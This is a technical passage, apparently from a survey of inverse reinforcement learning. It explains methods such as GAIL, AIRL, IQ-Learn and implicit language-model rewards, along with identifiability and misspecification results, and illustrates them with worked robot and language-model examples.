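$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \bar\phi_{\text{expert}} - \mathbb{E}_{P(\xi \mid w)}\big[\phi(\xi)\big],$$

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. Each update raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more often than the model does, and learning stops when the counts match.

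Suppose the junction robot has a single feature, for turning left. At $w = 0$ the model turns left half the time and the robot turns left 80% of the time, so the gradient is 0.3. Learning stops at $w = \ln 4 = 1.386$, where the model also turns left 80% of the time. The maximum margin method found no preference in the same behaviour because it doesn't use the 80:20 split to measure how strong a preference is.

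We can now add a second feature for being in the left room. The two features always occur together, so the data can't separate them. If both weights start at zero and the room feature, which comes later, counts 0.9 times as much as the turn feature, gradient ascent ends at weights of 0.766 for the turn and 0.689 for the room. A different starting point can give a different split that fits equally well, so the reward the algorithm returns depends on where the weights started.

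Calculating the model's feature counts requires the environment's transition probabilities and a sweep over the whole environment. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that the amount of computation grows with the number of states times the number of actions times the trajectory length. Doubling the side of a square grid therefore quadruples the computation. In large or continuous spaces, $Z(w)$ can become impossible to compute (*Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

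The method is still useful for small problems. Shah and colleagues used it on a six-by-six grid to infer the preferences of two kinds of simulated expert and which squares were off limits to both. Given 20 unlabelled trajectories, their algorithm correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares because no expert had happened to visit them.

### Adversarial training

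Someone who only wants to copy an expert may not need a reward. Ho and Ermon proved that if maximum entropy IRL can choose any reward function, training a policy on the reward it finds reproduces the expert's frequency of every state-action pair. The reward assigns values to these pairs that enforce the match. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy to match the frequencies directly.

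GAIL alternates between training two networks. One is the discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The other is the learner's policy, which receives a higher reward for steps with a higher $D(s,a)$. The method needs demonstrations and a way to run the learner in the environment, but not transition probabilities.

On most of the harder simulated robot tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance with almost every number of demonstrations tested. On a humanoid robot it matched the expert every time, while direct imitation of the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of expert performance. But GAIL needed about as many steps in the environment as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

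GAIL's discriminator does not provide a lasting reward. The best possible discriminator is $D = \rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are how often the expert and the learner take each action in each state. Once the learner matches the expert, $D$ equals one half everywhere, so every action gets the same reward.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the discriminator so that a reward survives. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses

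$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The learner's own probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is known and enters the formula directly, so the network learns only $f$. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is again one half, but this now requires $e^{f} = \pi_E(a \mid s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's policy.

Training repeats the following cycle:

1. Run the learner and collect its trajectories.
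2. Train the discriminator to separate them from the expert's.
3. Give each of the learner's steps the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
4. Improve the learner's policy using that reward.

The $-\log \pi$ term rewards randomness, so step 4 optimises the maximum entropy objective with $f$ as the reward. The learner changes throughout this cycle, whereas some other methods train a discriminator between two fixed policies.

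The logarithm of the expert's policy is the "habit" reward, which says nothing about goals. To obtain something more portable, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $h$ absorbs any potential-based shaping, and $g$ is the reward that the algorithm returns. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and chains of links connect every pair of states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step. The analyst therefore selects the reward by assuming that actions have no reward of their own.

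This assumption mattered when the environment changed. In one test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward for a simulated ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. With AIRL's state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, scored −59 and failed to move the ant forwards.

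In a maze whose wall had moved, the agent reached the goal consistently only with the version of AIRL whose reward depended on the state alone. When the reward could also depend on the action, it favored the agent's old path, which the wall now blocked.

Restricting the reward to states can hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward. GAIL scored 1,643, so computing a reward that could depend on actions did not make imitation worse.

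Researchers still use and extend AIRL. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) combines it with a controller based on fuzzy rules. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) argues that AIRL's policy step doesn't match any known adversarial objective, and derives the algorithm from a non-adversarial one.

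*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) points out that adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee that the learned reward matches the true one. It therefore trains the reward partly on known reward values for the expert's steps, which works only where someone already has those values.

### Rewards written as code

The reward networks in AIRL are hard to inspect. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) keeps an AIRL-style training score but replaces the network with a Python function that a person can read. Code has no gradient, so a language model searches for a good function by trial and revision.

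The language model first writes a set of candidate reward functions based on expert trajectories. Each candidate receives a fitness score, which is higher if the function gives large values to expert states and small values to states from random behaviour. The language model then revises promising candidates, given their source code and examples of states that they score wrongly. The search keeps the fittest functions and repeats. An optional last stage trains a policy on the best function and adds the policy's trajectories to the negative examples, which can expose loopholes in the function.

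Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks with instructions such as opening a door of a given colour. GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. When one reward function had to cover all the tasks, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 31% for GAIL and 95% for agents trained on the true reward. On a new task that required opening a matching door, GRACE's agents succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

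With the better of two language models, GRACE scored 6,085 on a simulated ant robot, compared with 5,521 for GAIL and 4,308 for AIRL, each with 200 demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid it scored 5,921, while GAIL and AIRL both scored above 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. Each robot task took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

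Several reward functions can perfectly separate expert states from the rest, so the choice also depends on what the language model tends to write. Readers can inspect the chosen function if the code is readable, but it may still be wrong. On a task with two doors, an early reward left agents stuck, and the language model then added intermediate rewards that rise along the expert's path. These rewards helped the agents learn, but they aren't evidence that the expert valued the intermediate steps.

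### Inverse soft Q-learning

AIRL and maximum entropy IRL search over rewards and have to work out how an agent would behave under each one. *IQ-Learn* (2021) searches over action values instead and calculates the reward at the end. At a temperature of 1, $Q$ determines both the soft-optimal policy and the soft value $V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the action value then recovers the reward:

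$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

In a random environment, $V(s')$ becomes an average over next states. For a fixed policy, $Q$ functions and rewards correspond one to one, so searching over $Q$ excludes no rewards. A single network provides the policy, the value and the reward, with no discriminator or inner loop of reinforcement learning. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) cites the loss's convexity in $Q$ as another advantage, because any local minimum is then a global minimum. This convexity doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network that represents $Q$.

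The correspondence doesn't remove the ambiguity. Adding the same number to all action values in a state leaves the policy unchanged but shapes the reward. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the method's loss in a form that shows how it settles the matter:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\lambda\big(V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big].$$

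The last term is the ordinary loss for imitating the expert's actions. The quantity in the inner brackets equals $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, which is the reward apart from a scale factor. The loss therefore favours rewards close to zero on the steps the expert took, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

If we hold the junction robot's policy at its true probabilities and minimise the squared term, turning left and being in the left room each receive a reward of 0.146, and turning right and being in the right room each receive −0.584. The advantage of left over right is therefore 0.730 for both the turn and the room. Maximum entropy IRL, starting from zero, gave advantages of 0.766 for the turn and 0.689 for the room for the same behaviour. Both answers fit the policy perfectly, and the difference comes entirely from the algorithms.

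In this form the method needs only a fixed set of demonstrations. It can also use samples from the learner, at extra cost.

### Reading a reward from a language model's probabilities

Much of the estimation is unnecessary when the policy is a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The next state is always the current state with that token added, so the transitions are known. Anyone with access to the model can also read the probability of each token instead of estimating it from samples.

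Two formulas turn these probabilities into a reward. One compares a tuned model with its baseline. For whole replies, the reward is $\beta \log \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus an unknown number for each prompt. The same argument works token by token. If the model is optimal for a reward with a KL penalty, its policy satisfies

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s').$$

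Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s) - V(s').$$

When we sum the formula over the tokens of a reply, the intermediate values cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the end of the reply is zero, so the only value left is that of the prompt, $V(x)$, which is the unknown number in the whole-reply formula. Dropping it leaves the implicit reward, $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The implicit reward ranks replies to the same prompt exactly as the training reward did, provided that tuning reached the optimum of this objective and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the baseline used in the penalty. If either condition fails, the formula still gives a number for every reply, but that number may not reflect the training reward.

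The other formula needs only one model. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A soft-optimal policy is also a softmax, of action values. If we treat the logit $z(s,a)$ as the action value, inverse soft Q-learning gives the "endogenous reward":

$$r(s,a) = z(s,a) - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{z(s',a')}.$$

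This is the reward behind the training text only if the text's writers were close to soft-optimal for some reward and the logits are the soft action values for that reward.

*LC-ERD* (2026) presents a proof that the logits of a model trained to predict the next token are equivalent to soft action values. In one sense this is always true, because any set of logits is the soft $Q$ function of some reward. But the people who wrote the training text may not have had that reward.

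Training also doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10 (88% and 12%), so the standard loss for predicting the next token is the same for both. But raising all the logits in one state by 10 raises the endogenous reward of every token there by 10 and lowers the reward of the token that led there by $10\gamma$. This is potential shaping again, and it makes the division of reward among tokens depend partly on the arbitrary level of the network's logits.

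The effect of the endogenous reward also depends on whether a new policy is trained with an entropy bonus. A common simplification sets each token's reward to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The best policy for this reward is the original model if the entropy bonus is the right size, but without the bonus, the best one-step choice is always the most probable token. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes the result in open-ended writing as a bias towards trivial text. Its correction uses two models, a generalist and a specialist fine-tuned on good writing in the field, so that text doesn't earn a high reward merely for being common.

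### Experiments on fine-tuned language models

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested inverse soft Q-learning as a replacement for supervised fine-tuning. Their loss reduces to supervised fine-tuning when $\lambda = 0$, so the two methods can be compared directly. They trained a PaLM 2 model and T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, school mathematics and translation.

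Inverse soft Q-learning slightly improved task performance and more clearly increased the variety of replies. The gains were larger for small datasets and for tasks with long answers. On the smallest summarisation datasets, performance got worse as training continued with ordinary fine-tuning, but not with inverse soft Q-learning.

GAIL was harder to use. With T5, it had to start from a model that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning, and with PaLM 2, it was very difficult to stabilise.

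The offline version, which uses only the demonstrations, added a modest amount of training time. On the smallest T5 model, one update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for ordinary fine-tuning and 451 for GAIL. On the largest, the times were 1,355, 1,031 and 1,410 milliseconds, respectively. Generating the model's own replies during training added 443 milliseconds on the smallest model and 1,823 on the largest. This made the replies more varied but barely improved accuracy.

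Nobody knows the true reward behind human-written text, so Wulfmeier and colleagues checked the recovered rewards against standard measures of quality. They added up the reward over each generated reply and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the replies' quality scores. For this test, training also included some of the model's own replies.

| Task and measure | Inverse soft Q-learning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
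|---|---|---|
| Summaries: word overlap with a reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation: phrase overlap with a reference | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics: correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The right-hand column in effect tests the endogenous reward, because it comes from a model trained only to predict the next token. That reward had almost no relation to quality on any of the tasks. The left-hand column shows that a different training loss can put useful information into the reward.

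The two highest correlations were with measures of overlap with human-written references, so they may mostly show that the reward is higher for text that resembles the demonstrations. The correlation with correctness was much weaker. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because the score in mathematics depends only on the final number, which is a small part of the reply.

### Why implicit rewards generalise poorly

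In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the implicit reward more directly by comparing it with an explicit reward model. Both were trained from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit model computes its score from the network's hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes the prompt and the reply, while the implicit model's score is $\beta \log \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

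Earlier work had found that implicit models rank unfamiliar replies less accurately. One proposed explanation was that their task is harder. An implicit model raises the score of a correct answer by raising its probability, so it might have to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them.

Razin and colleagues proved that this isn't necessary. To score correct answers higher than wrong ones by a margin $\delta$, a model needs to raise the correct answers' probability by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 1$, a probability of one in a billion need only rise to about three in a billion, and the model will still almost never produce a correct answer.

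An experiment confirmed this by having models recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't generate any correct routes.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to the model's dependence on exact wording. A training step on an explicit model raises the score of any reply whose hidden representation resembles that of the preferred reply. Replies with similar meanings often have similar representations, so paraphrases of the preferred reply often score higher too. A training step on an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens. Because probabilities add up to one, this lowers the probability of other tokens that could have appeared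 in the same place, including synonyms. The score of a paraphrase can therefore fall when the score of the original rises.

To isolate this effect, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had learned a preference that reversed when the wording changed.

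The effect was smaller but still present with ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated replies | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
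| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, however, the implicit models were about ten percentage points more accurate on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Their theory holds the hidden representations fixed, and its strongest result covers only replies of one token. The experiments had neither restriction and still showed the predicted weakness to changes in wording.

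These failures don't contradict the derivation of the implicit reward, which assumes that the model is optimal over all possible replies. A model trained on a finite set of preference pairs can fit every pair and still give other replies probabilities far from that optimum. Reading the probabilities exactly doesn't correct this error, because the error is in the policy itself.

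## Wrong assumptions about how behaviour reflects reward

The robot at the junction turns left 80% of the time. Under a softmax model, going left is therefore worth more to the robot than going right. Someone who thinks the steering is wired backwards, so that the robot usually does the opposite of what its reward favours, would conclude that going right is worth more, and no observation of the robot's turns would contradict them. IRL therefore needs a behavioural model. If that model is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong even with unlimited data, and some ambiguity remains even if the model is correct.

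### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

An observer might try to infer the behavioural model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails. They call the behavioural model a planner. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer is assumed to know the environment and the policy perfectly, which leaves nothing more to learn from watching. The argument then runs as follows:

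1. Behaviour alone rules out no reward. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$.
2. The usual way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. The complexity of a planner and reward is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both, known as Kolmogorov complexity.
3. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy.
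4. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex, so a preference for simplicity selects against it.

A robot that always turns left illustrates step 4. Three absurd pairs of planner and reward produce this behaviour. The first combines a planner that turns left whatever the reward with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. The third combines a planner that minimises immediate reward with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does. Writing each pair takes only the policy and a few extra lines of code.

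Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. The pair $(-p, -R)$ then produces the same policy as $(p, R)$ and is almost exactly as simple. The robot with backwards steering is an example.

Steps 3 and 4 hold for any programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. Step 5 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing a reasonable pair therefore adds information about the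 judge that the policy doesn't contain.

Regret is the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return possible. If every reward remains possible, then whatever an assistant does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help, because the unknown planner can explain that behaviour too.

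### Replies to the argument

The conjecture in step 5 may be false. Human behaviour comes from brains that represent goals and make plans, so the shortest description of a person's policy might contain something like the intended planner and reward. The intended pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. Simplicity would no longer count against it, but would still not select it over them or over the reversed pair, which would remain just as simple.

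Another objection is that the same argument would also apply to physics. A history of the universe can be split into laws and initial conditions in many ways, yet physicists use simplicity to help choose among them. However, two splits that give the same history make the same predictions about it, whereas an assistant that maximises $R$ acts very differently from one that maximises $-R$.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help either. Counting running time as well as program length still favours the planner that ignores the reward, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes the three absurd pairs above, but a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

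Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People routinely judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

Assumptions about how behaviour reflects reward can be weaker than strict optimality. In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors started with a planner close to noisy rationality and let it adapt to an agent's systematic errors, although Skalse and Abate report that this approach met significant practical challenges. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

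Data other than behaviour can also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. Her cards suggest that she will win, but Bob's confidence suggests that he will. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below half, she wants him to win. She calls in both cases, but the algorithms differ, so inspecting hers could reveal what she wants. This requires knowing what the algorithm's internal quantities represent, which is hard to work out for a brain or a neural network.

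### Which wrong models still give a correct reward

Most IRL algorithms assume one of the three standard models of behaviour. Skalse and Abate work out how far an agent can depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They assume unlimited data and let the algorithm return any reward that fits the policy under its assumed model. The assumed model is robust to a given departure only if every reward the algorithm could return is correct, whatever the agent's true reward.

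They use two standards of correctness, both for a fixed environment and discount factor. The looser standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No departure allowed | No departure allowed |
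| Boltzmann-rational | The agent takes every action sometimes, and its most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | The agent is Boltzmann-rational with a different temperature |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | The agent maximises causal entropy with a different entropy weight |

A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the junction robot has a temperature of 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred advantage of going left is twice the true advantage. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

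The optimality model assumes that the agent takes every optimal action and no others. If the agent leaves out even one optimal action or includes even one worse action, the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policies.

The Boltzmann-rational model needs much weaker assumptions to identify the best actions. The agent can make errors in almost any pattern, as long as it chooses the best action most often. The formal result also requires the agent to take every action sometimes, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as very rare.

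Mistaking an entropy-seeking agent for a Boltzmann-rational one can reverse the inferred preference. In the example of the low-battery robot, suppose there are two strong chargers beyond the empty room, each worth 2, and the weak charger's reward is raised to 1.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth 1.9 and going right is worth 1.8, so going left is optimal. But at a temperature of 1, the entropy-seeking robot goes right 63% of the time, because it values the later choice between two chargers. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that going right is worth about 0.52 more than going left.

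### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

Even with the right kind of model, an observer can be wrong about how much the agent discounts the future or where its actions lead. Suppose the low-battery robot gets a reward of 90 from the weak charger on the left and 101 from a single strong charger on the right, which is one step further away. The robot is Boltzmann-rational, with temperature 1 and discount factor 0.9. Going right is worth $0.9 \times 101 = 90.9$, which is 0.9 more than going left, so the robot goes right 71% of the time.

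The observer knows that the weak charger is worth 90 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of the true 0.9. To explain the gap of 0.9 in value between the two chargers, the observer infers that the strong charger's reward is $90.9/0.91 \approx 99.9$. At the true discount factor, that reward is worth only $0.9 \times 99.9 \approx 89.9$, so the inferred reward wrongly makes going left optimal.

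The mistake would stay hidden if the observer trained a new robot with the same wrong discount factor, because going right would again be worth 90.9. It would also be harmless with the original rewards of 1 and 2, because the observer would infer about 1.98 for the strong charger and going right would still be optimal. The damage depends on how large the rewards are compared with the differences between action values.

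Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong. The result for discount factors excludes environments where actions don't affect the next state. They presumed at the time that small errors in these parameters would lead to similar optimal policies and rankings.

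In a later analysis, they found no such guarantee. They measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, tied to how much an agent could lose by optimising one instead of the other. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong at all, none of the standard models can guarantee a difference below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. An error in the discount factor matters because potential shaping cancels exactly only at the discount factor used to construct it. At any other, part of the shaping remains, and a large enough potential makes that part outweigh the true reward. An error in the transition probabilities matters because a policy depends only on each action's expected reward, not on how that reward divides among the possible next states. Two rewards can therefore have the same expected values under one set of probabilities and opposite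 ones under another.

These are worst-case results, so a small error won't always ruin the inferred reward. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad cases. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, a wrong discount factor is harmless because it doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid to explain why assuming the wrong transition probabilities is dangerous. When the agent tries to move right, it lands directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Suppose the agent gets −1 for landing directly right and 2 for landing diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to move right then earns $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$ on average, so the agent favours it. An observer who doesn't know the grid is slippery concludes that landing directly right is rewarded.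 On a grid that isn't slippery, an agent maximising this inferred reward would go right, even though going left earns more of the true reward.

Small errors in the measured policy can be just as serious when the agent has weak preferences. A Boltzmann-rational robot turns left 50.25% of the time if going left is worth 0.01 more than going right, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. The two rewards are opposites, but telling them apart would take tens of thousands of observations. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness, though their proof relies on rewards very close to zero. Assuming a minimum size for the reward would be a natural way to exclude such rewards.

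### When the agent is artificial

The developer of an artificial agent may know much of what an observer of people has to guess. The training code specifies the objective's discount factor and any entropy bonus or KL penalty. A language model's transitions are also known exactly. An outsider may know much less, since it can be hard to tell after training which discount factor produced a policy.

The training procedure also acts as a planner, since it takes a reward and returns a policy. The developer can train agents on rewards of their choice and see what policy each reward produces, which nobody can do with a person.

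But knowing the objective isn't the same as knowing that training reached its optimum. Suppose a language model can give three replies to a prompt, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The baseline gives them with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, so its average reward is 0.41. A policy-gradient step changes each reply's logit in proportion to the reply's probability times its reward above the average:

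| Reply | Reward | Baseline probability | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | −0.246 |
| B | 1 | 0.39 | +0.230 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | +0.016 |

A KL penalty doesn't affect this first step, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the baseline. After the step, the log-density ratio ranks B first, C second and A last, even though C has the highest reward. The baseline almost never produced C, so training had barely begun to reinforce it. An observer who treats the model as fully trained would wrongly conclude that B has the highest reward.

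Undertraining changed the log-density ratios unevenly, which altered the ranking, whereas a wrong temperature would have scaled them all by the same factor and preserved the ranking.

### Inferring a reward from an agent that is still learning

The update contains information that is not apparent from the undertrained policy. Dividing each change in the table by the reply's baseline probability gives −0.41, 0.59 and 1.59. Successive values differ by 1, as do the true rewards.

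Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, develop this idea for agents that act over many steps. They assume that the learner changes its policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most quickly increases its expected return. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\theta)$, where $\mu$ gives the policy's feature counts. With a learning rate of $\eta_t$, each update is

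$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \eta_t\,\nabla_\theta \mu(\theta_t)\,w.$$

If the observer knows the parameters, learning rates and gradients, the only unknown is $w$. The method chooses the weights that minimise the total squared difference between the two sides over all updates. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with a unique solution if the features affect the updates in sufficiently different ways.

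When the observer sees only trajectories, the method first imitates each successive policy to recover its parameters, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights until both stop changing. More trajectories from each policy and more observed updates both make the estimate more accurate, but the theoretical bound includes a gradient-estimation error that more updates don't remove. Ramponi and colleagues report that this error did not affect the recovered weights in their experiments.

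A learner can also visit states that an expert avoids. For example, a driver learning a new circuit gets into dangerous situations, and how the driver's behaviour changes afterwards is evidence about which states are bad. Once the policy is optimal, the gradient is zero, so there are no more informative updates. Learning from updates is therefore most useful before the policy is good enough for ordinary IRL.

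The method still needs a behavioural model, but one that describes how the agent learns. Jacq and co-authors had earlier assumed that every new policy improved on the last, but many learning algorithms and people don't improve every time. The gradient assumption can also be wrong, because many optimisers use momentum or scale each parameter's step separately. An observer therefore has to account for the actual update rule. A developer who saved the training settings and successive versions of the model can do this.

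Updates don't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping either, because shaping leaves the gradient unchanged. At the junction, rewarding the left turn and rewarding the left room still produce the same updates.

### Three meanings of a policy's reward

A trained agent may also pursue something other than its training reward. Suppose engineers reward the junction robot for being in the left room, and it learns to turn left 80% of the time. They then swap the corridors so that turning left leads to the other room, and the robot still turns left 80% of the time. "The robot's reward" could now mean either the reward used in training or a reward for turning left, which fits its behaviour.

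The training code rewarded the robot for being in the left room, so that is the training reward. It is a fact about the robot's history that the developers can look up. The successive updates provide evidence about it even if the final policy does not pursue it.

A rationalising reward is any reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal, or soft-optimal, in a given environment. Before the swap, a reward for the room, a reward for the turn and $\log \pi$ all qualify. Such rewards are easy to construct, so finding one is weak evidence about the agent.

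*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a broader result. It interprets a system as trying to maximise the chance that some goal event happens at least once, given the system's beliefs about its environment. Every system has an interpretation of this kind under which it acts optimally, although the interpretation may be trivial. For instance, any behaviour is optimal for a goal that no action can affect. Without limits on memory, only deterministic systems have an interpretation under which no other behaviour is optimal.

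A reward is predictive if, together with a fixed behavioural model, it correctly predicts what the agent does in new environments. The reward for turning left predicted the robot's behaviour after the swap, and the training reward did not. Calling a reward predictive is a stronger claim than saying it rationalises the original behaviour, and it can fail because an agent's behaviour across several environments may not fit any single reward.

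Even a successful prediction depends on what the agent knows. McGregor and colleagues let the attributed beliefs vary along with the goal, whereas ordinary IRL treats the environment as known. The robot might still be trying to reach the left room but have an outdated map of the corridors. Letting it learn the new layout would help distinguish an outdated map from a preference for turning left, because a robot that wants to reach the left room should then change direction.

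Which meaning of "reward" is relevant depends on the purpose. A rationalising reward may be enough to reproduce the robot's behaviour in the original corridors, but forecasting its behaviour elsewhere requires a predictive reward. Experiments that compare an inferred reward with a known training reward measure how well a method recovers the training reward. A method could do well on that test and still wrongly predict that the robot will turn right after the swap.

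## Labels that record only which policy produced a trajectory

Source labels come from a pair of policies, so they require no behavioural model. An engineer picks policies P and Q, samples one reply from each to the same prompt, and marks P's reply as chosen and Q's as rejected without reading either. Repeating this for many prompts produces a dataset in the same format as human preference data, so the same training code runs on it.

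Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used such labels to improve a language model without a human or AI judge. The chosen replies came from an existing fine-tuning dataset and the rejected ones from the model. After each round, the newly trained model generated the rejected replies for the next. The model's average score on a public leaderboard's tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further supervised fine-tuning left scores flat or lowered them.

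In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) used source labels to teach a model rules such as leaving emojis out of emails to one's boss. The model answers a prompt, then revises its answer to follow the rule. The revision is labeled as chosen and the original as rejected. Stephan and colleagues call these pairs "synthetic two-policy preference data".

### Source labels and judgements

Human and AI judges choose between two replies based on the text, so their verdict should stay the same regardless of which models wrote the replies. A source label depends only on which policy produced each reply. If policies P and Q can each write either reply, the same two texts can correctly receive opposite labels in the dataset.

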